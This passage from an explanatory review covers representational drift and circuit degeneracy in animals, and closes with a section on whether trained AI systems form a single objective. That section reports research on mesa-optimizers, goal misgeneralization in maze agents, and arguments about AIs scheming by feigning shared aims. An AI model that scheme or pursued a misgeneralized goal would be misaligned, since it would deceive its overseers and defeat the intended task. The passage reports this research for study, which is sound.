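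*Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* (2026) describes earlier evidence that drift within a region resembles such rotations, and examines whether different regions rotate together. In *Single neuron representational drift in CA1 can be explained*, Faillace, Go and colleagues (2025) similarly attribute drift in part of the hippocampus to different alignments of a stable, low-dimensional pattern. *Memory engram stability and flexibility*, a 2024 review, cites evidence that low-dimensional patterns related to behaviour can persist as single neurons change.

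A fixed readout can still fail when the pattern is preserved. A downstream neuron that received input only from the first neuron would get different signals for the two turns at the start, but zero for both a month later. Researchers can rotate one day's data to match another's because they have both sets. In the brain, the receiving neurons would have to adjust their connections or drift in a matching way.

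A readout needs no adjustment if drift changes only activity that it ignores. Suppose two neurons fire at (5, 2) in one context and (2, 2) in another, and a month later at (5, 6) and (2, 6). Only the second neuron's activity has drifted, so a readout of the first still distinguishes the contexts. *The representation of context in mouse hippocampus is preserved despite neural drift* (2022) reports something like this over 32 days. The differences in activity between contexts were at right angles to the changes over time, so a decoder tuned to one period also worked in others.

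Drift doesn't always preserve the relationships between neural responses to different stimuli. In Schoonover's recordings, these relationships changed over time, at least for the chemically dissimilar odours in the experiment.

### Stability in the prefrontal cortex

Brain regions differ in how much their neural codes drift. Driscoll and colleagues note that many experiments on motor cortex found stable activity, although others found subtle shifts. Codes for different variables within one region can also differ in stability. In *Differential stability of task variable representations in retrosplenial cortex*, Franco and Goard (2024) found that codes for context and trial outcome were more stable than the code for the animal's choice.

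In *A persistent prefrontal reference frame across time and task rules*, Muysers, Chen and colleagues (2024) found much more stability in the medial PFC than Driscoll had found in parietal cortex. Eight mice smelled vanilla or coconut in the central arm of a maze, and the odour indicated whether to go to the left or right arm for food. The researchers recorded on 13 days over a 24-day period. A decoder trained on the first day predicted the mice's choices on the last day without a significant loss of accuracy. The cells' responses did drift somewhat, as the average correlation between a cell's spatial response on the first day and the last was only about 0.5.

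The researchers then swapped the odours' meanings for six of the mice, and later swapped them back. Decoders trained under the original rule still identified which way a mouse was going, both under the new rule and after the original was restored. By the time the mice had relearned the original rule, 29 to 68 days had passed since the last recording under it.

The code that persisted mainly represented the mouse's route. When the rule changed so that vanilla meant "right" instead of "left", neurons that had been active on the way to the left arm tended to stay active on that route. The mouse's position influenced about 68 percent of cells, compared with 26 percent for the location of the goal. Such a stable code would help a mouse follow either rule, but we cannot tell from it how the brain stores the current rule.

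The difference from parietal cortex is also hard to interpret. Muysers and colleagues concentrated on the 48 percent of neurons that were active on every recording day. This leaves out any cell that fell silent, which could make the population look more stable than it was. They also recorded from a deep layer of the cortex, while Driscoll recorded near the surface.

Ohno, Nomoto and Inokuchi (2025), in *The medial prefrontal cortex encodes procedural rules as sequential neuronal activity dynamics*, found much less stability in the same part of the PFC. Six mice had to wait in a zone at the end of a maze arm until a flashing light became steady, then run to a water port and lick within 10 seconds. Groups of neurons fired in sequences during parts of this procedure. The cells in these sequences overlapped modestly between days 1 and 2, but little between either of those days and day 6.

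These changes may not be drift, because the mice were still learning. They obtained water more reliably by day 6, and the waiting zone had moved to the opposite arm on day 4. Ohno and colleagues say that the cells in the sequences change daily, but they recorded on only three days. But learning doesn't always cause such a large turnover. *Neural ensembles in the murine medial prefrontal cortex process distinct information* (2023) reports high overlap between the groups of medial prefrontal cells active at two stages of visual learning. In Muysers's mice, responses were less stable before learning than after it, so the results of the two maze experiments may differ partly because the mice were at different stages of learning.

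There is less evidence about value. Muysers and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that found stable orbitofrontal responses in a task where animals had to respond or refrain. *Projection-specific Routing of Odor Information in the Olfactory Cortex* (2025) followed 87 olfactory neurons over three sessions of a similar task. Information about whether an odour was good or bad was more stable in neurons that project to the medial PFC than in neurons that project back to the olfactory bulb. Three sessions are too few to reveal drift over weeks, and neither task required animals to trade one good against another. It is therefore still unclear whether orbitofrontal cells keep the same value code for months.

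### Why neural codes drift

Neural responses may drift because the connections between neurons change at random, regardless of experience, or because learning changes them. *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* (2024) points out that purely random changes should make responses drift in no particular direction, whereas learning could push them in a direction that depends on experience.

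Schoonover and colleagues found that daily exposure to an odour slowed drift in the olfactory cortex, and that drift sped up again when the exposure stopped. They propose that the area constantly learns about new smells and overwrites old responses in the process, so what a mouse smells in its cage could change its responses to a test odour. In Muysers's prefrontal recordings, by contrast, a week without the task made no significant difference to drift.

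If new learning overwrites old codes, more learning should produce more drift, but the evidence is mixed. When Driscoll's mice learned what two new wall patterns meant, activity changed more within each session, but not across days. *Novel off-context experience constrains hippocampal representational drift*, by Elyasaf, Rubin and Ziv, reports that new experience outside the original context limits drift, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

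Random change and learning can also work together. Consider an artificial network with one middle unit, which multiplies an input $x$ by $w_1$, and an output unit, which multiplies the result by $w_2$. The task is to return the input unchanged, so any weights with $w_1w_2 = 1$ are correct:

| $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Activity of middle unit when $x = 1$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
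| 4 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |

If noise pushes the weights away from this set of solutions, the output becomes wrong and learning corrects the error. Noise that moves the weights along the set causes no error, so the middle unit's activity can drift indefinitely while performance stays the same.

Such drift can have a direction. Small random changes to the weights disturb the output by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2}$, which is about 1.4 for the first solution and 4.0 for the last. A network that keeps learning under noise should therefore tend to settle where noise disturbs the output less. A similar process might contribute to directional changes in the brain. For example, *Representational Drift and Learning-Induced Stabilization in the Olfactory Cortex* (2024) notes that drift in the hippocampus over hours comes with sparser activity, though other processes could also make activity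 sparser.

*Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* (2025) proposes a mechanism by which neural responses could drift even if learning did not change the connections between neurons. Drift in one region can also depend on another. In *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2025) studied mice revisiting familiar virtual environments. When they inhibited cells in the dentate gyrus, which supplies input to the rest of the hippocampus, drift in a downstream part of the hippocampus fell markedly. Drift was also concentrated around transitions between episodes instead of accumulating steadily. These results are evidence against the idea that hippocampal drift is only unavoidable noise in the cells that show it. They do not establish that drift is useful, although some researchers suggest that it helps the brain learn continually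 or record when an event happened.

### Finding a goal when neurons change

In a brain region whose neural code drifts, a list of "goal neurons" may go out of date. Suppose researchers identify cells that fire when a mouse seeks water, then find a month later that those cells no longer do. The mouse may still seek water in the same way, with other cells now carrying the signal. Silencing the original cells might then have little effect, even if it would have changed the mouse's behaviour a month earlier. Researchers would have to identify the cells again before drawing a conclusion from such an intervention.

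Drift could also make a shared code look like two separate ones. A decoder trained on a monkey's choices between juices in March might fail on its choices between nuts in April, either because the brain represents the values of juices and nuts in different formats or because a shared format changed between the recordings. Testing the decoder on juices again in April would help to distinguish these explanations. If it failed on those too, the failure with nuts would be little evidence that the codes were separate.

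A centralized representation could exist despite drift, because the definition requires that it be reused across contexts and affect choice, not that it always use the same cells. For example, the same population could represent the value of juices and nuts in one shared format today and in a different one next month, provided that the neurons that read it adjusted for both. The relationship between the population and those neurons would persist, but recordings from the population alone cannot reveal it.

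As in the lever task, the animals' goal never changed in Driscoll's and Muysers's experiments. To test whether a code for a goal drifts, experimenters would have to record the same neurons for weeks while the animal repeatedly switched between goals, such as getting food and getting water.

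## Different circuits that perform the same function

Within one animal, drift changes which neurons carry a signal. Two animals can also have different circuits from the start and still behave alike, so a goal representation found in one may not exist in the same form in the other. Much of what is known about how far circuits can differ while doing the same job comes from studies of the circuits that control the stomachs of crabs and lobsters, where researchers can recognize the same neurons in every animal.

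### Degeneracy and redundancy

*Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* (Edelman and Gally, 2001) defines degeneracy as the ability of structurally different elements to do the same job or produce the same output. Redundancy involves identical copies. A hospital with two diesel generators has a redundant power supply, while one with a diesel generator and a bank of batteries has a degenerate one. Either hospital still has power if one source breaks down, but only the second does if the diesel runs out. Degenerate parts can be interchangeable under some conditions and not under others.

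Degeneracy is the ability of structurally different components to perform the same function. In the genetic code, for example, the triplets GAA and GAG specify the same amino acid. Edelman and Gally argue that degeneracy is found throughout biology, from genes and cells to whole populations. Within one brain, it could explain why silencing a region sometimes leaves choices unchanged. It can also occur across individuals, whose circuits may use different components to do the same task.

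### Twenty million versions of a stomach circuit

The *pyloric rhythm* moves part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters. A small cluster of neurons called the stomatogastric ganglion produces it, and keeps producing it in a dish. Three groups of neurons fire in bursts in a fixed order. The first group sets the pace and inhibits the other two. As the inhibition wears off, a neuron called LP fires a burst, followed by a group called PY.

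Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated this circuit with one model cell for each group and seven synapses. Four of the synapses could have any of five strengths, from absent to very strong, and the other three could have any of six. The researchers also used five versions of the pacemaker cell, five of LP and six of PY, which differed in their ion channels. They simulated every combination, which came to

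$$5^4 \times 6^3 \times (5 \times 5 \times 6) = 20{,}250{,}000.$$

They compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters:

| | Number of circuits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All circuits | 20,250,000 | 100% |
| Correct pattern of bursts | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| Also within the lobsters' normal range on 15 measures of timing | 452,516 | 2.2% |

The realistic circuits differed greatly. All 150 combinations of model cells could produce a realistic rhythm, and across these circuits six of the seven synapses took every strength the researchers tried. The exception was the synapse from LP to PY, which was nearly always weak, as it is in real animals. Prinz and colleagues also picked out groups of circuits whose rhythms were within 10 percent of a chosen example on all 15 measures. Even within these groups, most synapses varied over the full range.

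About 98 percent of the circuits failed to produce a realistic rhythm, so the choice of parameters still matters. Whether a given synapse strength works depends on the rest of the circuit. For example, circuits with identical synapses produced very different rhythms when their cells had different channels.

### How much real animals vary

A database of models can show that different circuits *could* produce the same rhythm, but not that animals have such circuits. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues questioned this inference from models to animals, based on their own experiments and simulations.

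Measurements from crabs show considerable variation. In *Variable channel expression in identified single and electrically coupled neurons*, Schulz, Goaillard and Marder (2006) compared the same identified neurons in different crabs, measuring both the electrical currents and the messenger RNA from which cells make ion channels. In neurons that drive the crab's heart, the amount of messenger RNA for a given channel can vary threefold to ninefold from cell to cell.

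In *Functional consequences of animal-to-animal variation in circuit parameters*, Goaillard, Taylor and colleagues (2009) found that two synapses, one current and the expression of six channel genes all varied considerably between crabs, but correlated strongly with one another and with features of the rhythm. The relationships between these parameters therefore seem to vary less from animal to animal than the parameters themselves.

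### Why similar circuits fail differently

A simple cell can show how identical behaviour conceals different parameters. Each type of ion channel pulls the cell's voltage toward a particular level, its *reversal potential* $E$. The strength of the pull depends on the channel's *conductance* $g$, which is how easily ions pass through. The voltage settles at the weighted average

$$V = \frac{g_1E_1 + g_2E_2 + \dots}{g_1 + g_2 + \dots}.$$

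Suppose two cells each have one type of channel that reverses at +50 millivolts and another that reverses at −70. Cell B has twice as much of both as cell A. We then add the same third conductance, of size 2 and reversing at 0 millivolts, to each:

| Cell | Conductance at +50 mV | Conductance at −70 mV | Voltage at first | Voltage after the addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | −40 mV | About −27 mV |
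| B | 2 | 6 | −40 mV | −32 mV |

At first, both cells settle at −40 millivolts because only the ratio of their conductances matters, which is the same in both. The new channels move both voltages toward zero, but cell B's voltage changes less because its original conductances are larger. If the cells fire above −30 millivolts, cell A now fires and cell B stays silent. A recording made before the change would not have revealed this difference.

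Heat and acidity also change the balance between channels, because they affect some types more than others. The comparison is not exact, since they mostly change channels that a cell already has. If heat only doubled the first conductance in both cells, their voltages would still match. But real neurons have many more types of channel and can reach the same voltage with different mixtures, so a change that affects the types unequally can produce different voltages in cells that previously matched.

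Tang, Taylor and colleagues (2012), in *Robustness of a Rhythmic Circuit to Short- and Long-Term Temperature Changes*, warmed the dissected nervous systems of 32 crabs in steps from 7 to 31°C. Up to 23°C, the rhythm became about four times as fast, while the relative timing of the bursts hardly changed. Above 23°C, most circuits became irregular or stopped, at temperatures that differed between animals, although a few kept a strong rhythm even at 31°C.

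The researchers analysed only circuits that recovered when cooled again, so permanent damage does not explain the failures. Crabs that had lived in cold water for at least three weeks had less regular rhythms at high temperatures, so the animals' recent past explains some of the variation. Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013), in *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, found similar behaviour in models of the pacemaker cells. Models that behaved alike at 11°C behaved very differently at high temperatures. They failed in two distinct ways, which resembled failures in real crabs, and each model's parameters at 11°C determined how it failed.

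Acidity had a similar effect. Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018), in *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly*, exposed 15 of these circuits to solutions from pH 5.5 to 10.4. The rhythm generally stayed strong between 6.1 and 8.8, but the animals differed at the extremes. For example, two circuits faded or fell silent at 5.5, but at 10.4 one became slow and weak while the other kept a strong rhythm. Haley and colleagues think the animals probably differed because their underlying conductances did. That is plausible, but a more direct test would be to measure each animal's conductances first and predict from them how its rhythm will fail.

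A circuit can also lose some of its tolerance without a visible change in its activity. Hampton, Kedia and Marder (2024), in *Alterations in network robustness upon simultaneous temperature and pH perturbations*, combined heat with acid or alkaline solutions. In extreme pH, the rhythms looked much the same as at normal pH until close to the temperature at which they broke down, but that temperature was lower.

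### Rats that solve one task in different ways

The crab experiments concern a rhythm, which involves no choice. In *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* (2024), Pagan, Tang and colleagues looked for degeneracy in a task modelled on the one that Mante and colleagues gave to monkeys. Rats heard a rapid 1.3-second series of short tones, each from the left or the right and either high or low. A cue at the start of each trial signalled one of two contexts. In one, the rat had to turn toward the side that played more tones. In the other, it had to turn right if most tones were high and left if most were low. The same series could therefore require opposite responses in the two contexts.

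In Mante's account, as activity settles after a push $u$ from the evidence, it shifts along the decision line by $s \cdot u$, where $s$ is the selection vector. To do the task, a rat needs a tone's location to have a larger effect when location matters (REL) than when it is irrelevant (IRR). Pagan and colleagues split this difference into two parts:

$$s_{\text{REL}}\cdot u_{\text{REL}} - s_{\text{IRR}}\cdot u_{\text{IRR}} = \bar{s}\cdot(u_{\text{REL}}-u_{\text{IRR}}) + (s_{\text{REL}}-s_{\text{IRR}})\cdot\bar{u}.$$

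The bars stand for averages over the two contexts. The first part comes from a change in the input and the second from a change in how the circuit responds to it. A change in the input can act along the decision line (*direct*) or at right angles to it (*indirect*), so there are three ways to do the task. In this made-up example, the first number in each pair is movement along the line and the second is movement off it:

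| What changes with context | Push: relevant, irrelevant | Selection vector: relevant, irrelevant | Difference in shift at once | Difference after settling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input, directly | (1, 0), (0, 0) | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Input, indirectly | (0, 1), (0, 0) | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Selection vector | (0, 1), (0, 1) | (1, 1), (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |

All three end with the same difference between relevant and irrelevant tones, so a rat could perform well using any one of them or a mixture. They differ in speed, because only a direct change in the input separates the tones immediately. To measure this speed, Pagan and colleagues recorded 3,495 neurons in the frontal cortex of seven well-trained rats. The speed varied widely between rats, and even within one rat, the speed for location did not predict the speed for pitch.

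Some of this spread could be measurement error, since one rat supplied 2,047 neurons and another only 54. But the theory also predicts how the rats should behave. If context takes effect slowly, it has no time to change the influence of a tone just before the decision, so that tone should count about the same whether or not it is relevant. Even the last tone should count more when it is relevant if context takes effect at once. The neural and behavioural measures were correlated as predicted (−0.73), even though the researchers calculated them from different tones. The correlation is based on only 14 points, two from each rat, but measurement error alone would be unlikely to produce it.

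The method could not distinguish an indirect change in the input from a change in the selection vector, so it could not determine where context acts. Context must act within the decision area itself to change the selection vector, but it could change the input by acting in sensory areas or on the pathways that lead from them. Two rats could therefore follow the same rule equally well while it takes effect in different parts of their brains.

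These results also weaken the common argument that if a trained artificial network solves a task in a certain way, the brain probably does too. A change in the selection vector became a leading hypothesis about the brain because Mante's trained network used it. When Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 networks on the task, most reached nearly the same solution. But they could also build networks by hand that used any mixture of the three mechanisms, and an analysis like Mante's could not distinguish these networks from each other or from the animals. Training had produced only a small part of the range of solutions that fit the data.

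### Do networks trained on one task become alike?

Other network experiments found more variety. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks trained with identical settings reached qualitatively different solutions. Their outputs matched during training, but inputs outside the training set exposed the differences, much as heat did in the crabs. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) also found several internal structures in networks that had learned to switch between rhythms, but the units that produced the slowest rhythm were relatively independent in most training runs.

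By contrast, *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) notes that on many tasks from neuroscience, training favours simple solutions so strongly that different networks end up with practically the same one. How much circuits with the same function differ therefore seems to depend on the task and on what researchers compare.

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, examined this systematically with 3,400 networks and four tasks. In one task, the network had to remember the last signal, +1 or −1, on each of several channels. The others were comparing two pulses separated by a delay, producing a wave of a given frequency, and keeping track of position from speed and direction. The researchers trained 50 networks from different random starting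 points under each condition and compared them at three levels:

1. *Weights*, meaning the strengths of the connections between units. The researchers first reordered the units to match as well as possible, so a mere difference in numbering did not count.
2. *Dynamics*, meaning how activity develops over time.
3. *Behaviour* on trials that were longer than those in training, usually twice as long.

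They varied four factors, including *feature learning* and *regularization*. Feature learning is how much training changes a network's internal responses instead of relying on the random ones it started with. Regularization adds a penalty during training, for example for having many nonzero connections.

| Factor that increases | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
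| Difficulty of the task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Size of the network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Regularization | More alike | More alike | More alike |

Harder tasks made the networks' dynamics more alike. In the memory task, a network with three channels needs $2^3 = 8$ stable states, one for each combination of signals, while a network with 16 channels needs 65,536. Fewer ways of organizing activity can produce 65,536 stable states than can produce eight. Making the networks remember for longer, or report a second quantity, also made their dynamics more alike.

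The weights became *less* alike on harder tasks. Huang and colleagues suggest this is partly because harder tasks require larger changes to the weights from their random starting points, which leaves them more spread out. As tasks get harder, two networks can therefore carry out nearly the same computation with increasingly different connections.

Regularization made networks more alike at all three levels, probably because it removes features unnecessary for the task. Larger networks were also more alike, but only when the researchers held feature learning constant. Otherwise, they tend to rely more on their random initial responses, which can make their dynamics less alike.

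Networks can have similar dynamics without having similar codes. When Huang and colleagues compared the networks' patterns of activity without regard to how they develop over time, the four factors did not have the same effects as they had on dynamics. This matters because many decoders of goals and values use such patterns. All four tasks were simple, and the researchers treated networks as equivalent if their errors in training were similar. The trends might not hold for a task that allows several quite different strategies.

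### Carrying a finding from one individual to another

Despite degeneracy, a location found in one individual sometimes applies to another. Every crab has an LP neuron with the same role in the rhythm, even though the neuron's channels vary between crabs. Researchers cannot match individual neurons this way in the mammalian cortex. They can match regions, but Pagan's rats may differ even in the region where context takes effect.

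It is riskier to assume that the details of a code, or the effect of an intervention, will carry over from one animal to another. In the conductance example, the same added channels made one cell fire and left the other silent. Similarly, stimulating the cells that seem to represent a goal might redirect one monkey and have little effect on another. Researchers would need to identify the code again in each animal and test it under conditions that push the circuit beyond its usual range.

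Averaging across individuals does not solve this problem. In the two-weight network used to illustrate drift, weights of 4 and 0.25 return the input unchanged, and so do weights of 0.25 and 4. But a network with the average weights, 2.125 and 2.125, would multiply the input by about 4.5. An average across subjects could likewise describe a mechanism that no subject uses. *Diverse and flexible behavioral strategies arise in recurrent neural networks* notes that most studies still treat differences in behaviour between subjects as noise and average them out.

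None of this excludes a centralized representation within each individual. Suppose we record two neurons in each of three monkeys, and that their firing represents a value $v$ as follows:

| Monkey | Juice worth $v$ | Nuts worth $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | $(v, 0)$ | $(v, 0)$ |
| B | $(0, v)$ | $(0, v)$ |
| C | $(0, v)$ | $(v, 0)$ |

A decoder trained on monkey A's juices would fail on the juices of both monkey B and monkey C. But B, like A, uses one format for both goods, while C uses two. Only a cross-condition test within each monkey would show this difference. A's or B's code would count as centralized only if choice also depended on it.

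Degeneracy allows circuits to differ but does not require them to. Some neural codes carry over between individuals, as the code for trial outcomes in the insular cortex did between mice.

Pagan's rats come close to showing both variety between individuals and a shared format within each one. The rats differed in how they selected the relevant evidence, but within each rat, activity moved toward a left or right choice along nearly the same line in both contexts, with an average angle of only 1.6 degrees between the two lines. Silencing one of the recorded areas in three other rats impaired their performance, so the task depends on that area, though not necessarily on that pattern of activity. The shared pattern also represented which way to turn, not what the rat wanted.

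## Whether generalization centralizes the objectives of artificial learners

Each of Pagan's rats reused one pattern of activity for its choices in both contexts. An artificial learner that must handle many situations might go further and reuse a single representation of its objective. Some AI safety researchers expect this because it would let the learner generalize with fewer resources. Others expect training to produce many separate drives, each active in different situations.

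### Why one stored objective could be economical

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an *optimizer* if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Behaviour alone does not show whether a system does this. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the optimizing. Training a network is also optimization, because it searches through possible weights. If training finds a network that runs a search of its own, the paper calls that network a *mesa-optimizer*. The criterion used in training is the *base objective*, and the one the network uses in its own search is the *mesa-objective*.

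They argue that training could produce such networks because it tends to favour simple solutions. Listing every turn through a long maze takes a lot of information, whereas a general method for solving any maze is fairly short. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it might find the general method even from a single maze.

A small count extends this argument to goals. Suppose a network has to be able to pursue any of 5 goals in any of 20 contexts:

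| Design | What the network stores | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Separate habits | A mapping from situations to actions for every combination of context and goal | 20 × 5 = 100 |
| Shared planner | A model of each context, a description of each goal, and a planner that combines them | 20 + 5 = 25, plus the planner |

If all the items are the same size, the second design is shorter as long as the planner is smaller than 75 items. A sixth goal would add 20 mappings to the first design but only one item to the second.

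The saving depends on having several goals. With a single goal, separate habits need 20 mappings, while the other design needs 20 context models, the goal and the planner. There is therefore less reason to store the goal separately in a network that always pursues the same one, unless the contexts have a lot in common, as mazes do. The count is a reason to share one planner across the five goals, which is different from having a single objective that covers all five. A network could use the same planner to look for food or water and still have no way to decide how much water to give up for some food.

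Hubinger and colleagues also argue that variety favours search. They imagine $N$ situations, each of which requires its own policy. Training supplies $P$ bits of optimization, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate policies. It can spend $f(x)$ of these bits on building a search that contributes $x$ bits in whatever situation the network meets, and divide the rest among the situations. Each situation then gets

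$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x.$$

Suppose $P$ is 1,000 and each bit of search takes 20 bits of training, so $f(x) = 20x$. With 10 situations, training gives each one 100 bits if it builds no search, but only 50 if it puts everything into search. With 100 situations, each one gets 10 bits without search and still gets 50 with it. Under these assumptions, search is worth building once there are more than 20 situations.

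Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable simplifications, and they also describe pressures against search. Search takes time, so limits on computation favour habits that training has prepared in advance. Training changes a network in small steps, so it may never reach a search algorithm if a half-built one is useless. They thought a collection of finely tuned heuristics was the more favourable design for many networks of the time.

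Even a network with an internal objective might not have a simple one. Working out how each action affects a distant goal can take a lot of computation, so training may build in several nearer goals, or *proxies*, instead. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which produced people who care directly about things like food, pain and company. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe might slightly reduce its chance of having children twenty years later. More complex environments offer more proxies, so the variety that favours search may also increase the number of goals the network searches for ways to achieve.

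### The case for many contextual drives

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed a rival picture, called shard theory, in 2022. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner worked, illustrates the theory with friendship. When a friend smiles, a person's reward circuitry activates and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke. Over time, this produces a *shard*, an influence on decisions that activates in similar situations. The Alignment Forum's page on *Shard Theory* applies the term to both biological and artificial networks. An agent could have many shards without a single objective covering them all.

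In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) criticize the assumption that a network has a *goal slot*, a place where its goal could be replaced with another that the system would pursue just as competently. Their main target is the argument that future AIs will probably scheme, by pretending to share people's aims while pursuing their own. Belrose later described the criticism of goal slots as a fallback for readers who were not convinced by the essay's main objection. But that criticism also applies to the count of contexts and goals, because the design with a shared planner has a goal slot.

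Belrose and Pope favour *goal reductionism*, the view that a goal is a summary of patterns in behaviour rather than their underlying cause. They also argue that goal slots are inefficient, because a system ready for any goal has to keep information irrelevant to its current goal and cannot specialize in it. Amir and colleagues give an example that helps explain this inefficiency. Someone who only wants to reach a park can treat all the routes there as equivalent, but someone who also wants coffee has to distinguish the routes that pass a café. In their theory, a goal determines which distinctions an agent's model of the world contains, so the goal and the model develop together.

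This could remove the saving in the count. Suppose each of the 100 mappings has to track 10 features of its context, for a total of 1,000 features. If the five goals depend on completely different features, a context model that serves all of them has to track 50. Twenty such models also track 1,000 features, and the shared design ends up longer because it also needs the goals and the planner. But if 8 of the 10 features matter for every goal, each context model tracks only $8 + 5 \times 2 = 18$, for a total of 360. The shared design is therefore much shorter when different goals depend on mostly the same facts.

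Belrose and Pope also argue that an explicit internal objective may be a poor guide to behaviour. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes plans for an operation and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. The hospital's behaviour then depends on both the proposed plans and the classifier's scores. With a huge number of plans, Belrose and Pope expect the classifier to pick one that exploits its errors, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than an ingenious plan for avoiding lawsuits. This is a good reason not to predict a system's behaviour from one component, although the hospital's choices would still depend on the classifier.

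One reply to *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* points out that at least some people seem to have internal goals. Its author is unsure whether the human brain has anything like a goal slot, but thinks that some change to a person's brain would make them coherently pursue something else.

Other replies concern simplicity. One commenter imagines an idealized computer that reads random bits as its program. Each extra bit halves a program's probability, so a much shorter program is overwhelmingly more likely. Another participant sees no reason to apply this argument to neural networks. Belrose and Pope add that "simplicity" is ambiguous. If a simple solution is one with a short description, in a language chosen to give likely solutions short descriptions, we have to know which solutions are likely before we can tell which are simple. A saving of 75 items would therefore matter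 a great deal if training favours networks that need fewer such items, but nobody has shown that it does.

### Goals in agents trained on mazes

An agent's training often leaves its goal ambiguous. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns a reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach doors" and "reach red things" earn the same reward, so only a new maze, with a blue door and some other red object, would show which one the agent pursues.

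Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this problem in 2022 with an agent trained to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end of the level. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent stays competent but pursues an unintended goal.

In 2023, Turner and colleagues studied the internal activity of a network trained to find cheese near the top right corner of mazes. In new mazes, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes toward the corner. They found eleven channels, or groups of units, that tracked the cheese's location, and they could partly redirect the agent by changing their activity. The network therefore had representations of a goal that influenced its behaviour, but these were redundant and spread out, and the agent's goal depended on the context.

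In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) varied the training itself. Their agents moved through 8-by-8 mazes that contained a coloured shape, such as a red cross. An agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal object and lost 0.1 for every other move. Brown and Young trained 12 agents, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes. They then trained separate copies of each agent on a second goal, one of eight red or black objects, which produced 96 more agents. They trained another 190 agents with distractor objects that did not affect the reward.

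To measure preferences, the researchers put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They used 24 objects, including some with colours and shapes that had never been goals, and ran 100 mazes for each of the 276 pairs. They then fitted a single score to each object. Leaving out near-ties, the scores predicted which object an agent would reach more often in 89.7 percent of the pairs not used for fitting. The agent's choices could have been erratic, because training had not rewarded any particular choice between objects that had never been goals.

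The agents' choices generally depended more on shape than colour. The agents also retained preferences from the first stage. For example, an agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new feature.

Brown and Young explain these results with a model in which every feature has a value, an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training moves the goal object's value to a fixed target. In a simplified version, all features start at 0 and are equally easy to learn, and the target is 2:

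| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the second row, the first stage raises the values of red and diamond to 1 each. A red cross is then already worth 1, so the second stage adds only 1 more, split between red and cross. The cross ends up worth half as much as it does to an agent trained only on red crosses. Reversing the order of the stages swaps the values of diamond and cross. If the goals were a blue diamond and a red cross, which share no feature, all four features would end at 1 in either order. Brown and Young likewise found that order had a strong effect only when the two goals shared a feature.

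The full model lets some features be easier to learn than others and lets training on one feature change the value of another. Its average prediction error was 0.151, compared with 0.204 for a version that left out everything before the last stage and 0.368 for a uniform guess. A version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well, at 0.153. An agent's earlier goals therefore matter a lot, but their order explains little of the overall variation in preferences.

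These results come from one type of network and one training method, with a single agent for each training history. The feature values describe behaviour, and Brown and Young did not look for them inside the networks. The results are also not a strong test of the argument from economy, because each agent had only one goal at a time. Going by the count of contexts and goals, an agent with a single goal gains little from storing it separately.

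The experiment does show that a scalar training reward need not produce a scalar objective. Every agent learned from a single number, but describing its preferences required separate values for several colours and shapes. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, a network's actions no longer depend on the base objective once it is trained, so the reward resembles Sripada's learning-phase currency. The same reward could produce a planner with one goal, a collection of habits or several competing drives, as long as the result performed well in training.

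### Consistent choices from separate causes

Since one score per object predicts the agents' choices so well, it is tempting to conclude that the networks compute that score. But separate circuits could produce the same choices. Suppose one circuit pulls an agent toward crosses with a strength of 2, another toward red objects with a strength of 1 and a third toward blue objects with a strength of 0.5. The pulls add up, and the agent chooses object A over object B with probability

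$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(v_A-v_B)}},$$

where $v$ is the total pull toward an object. A blue cross has a total of 2.5 and a red ring has 1, so the agent chooses the cross 82 percent of the time. No unit in the network has to represent the number 2.5, because each circuit can act on the agent's movements directly.

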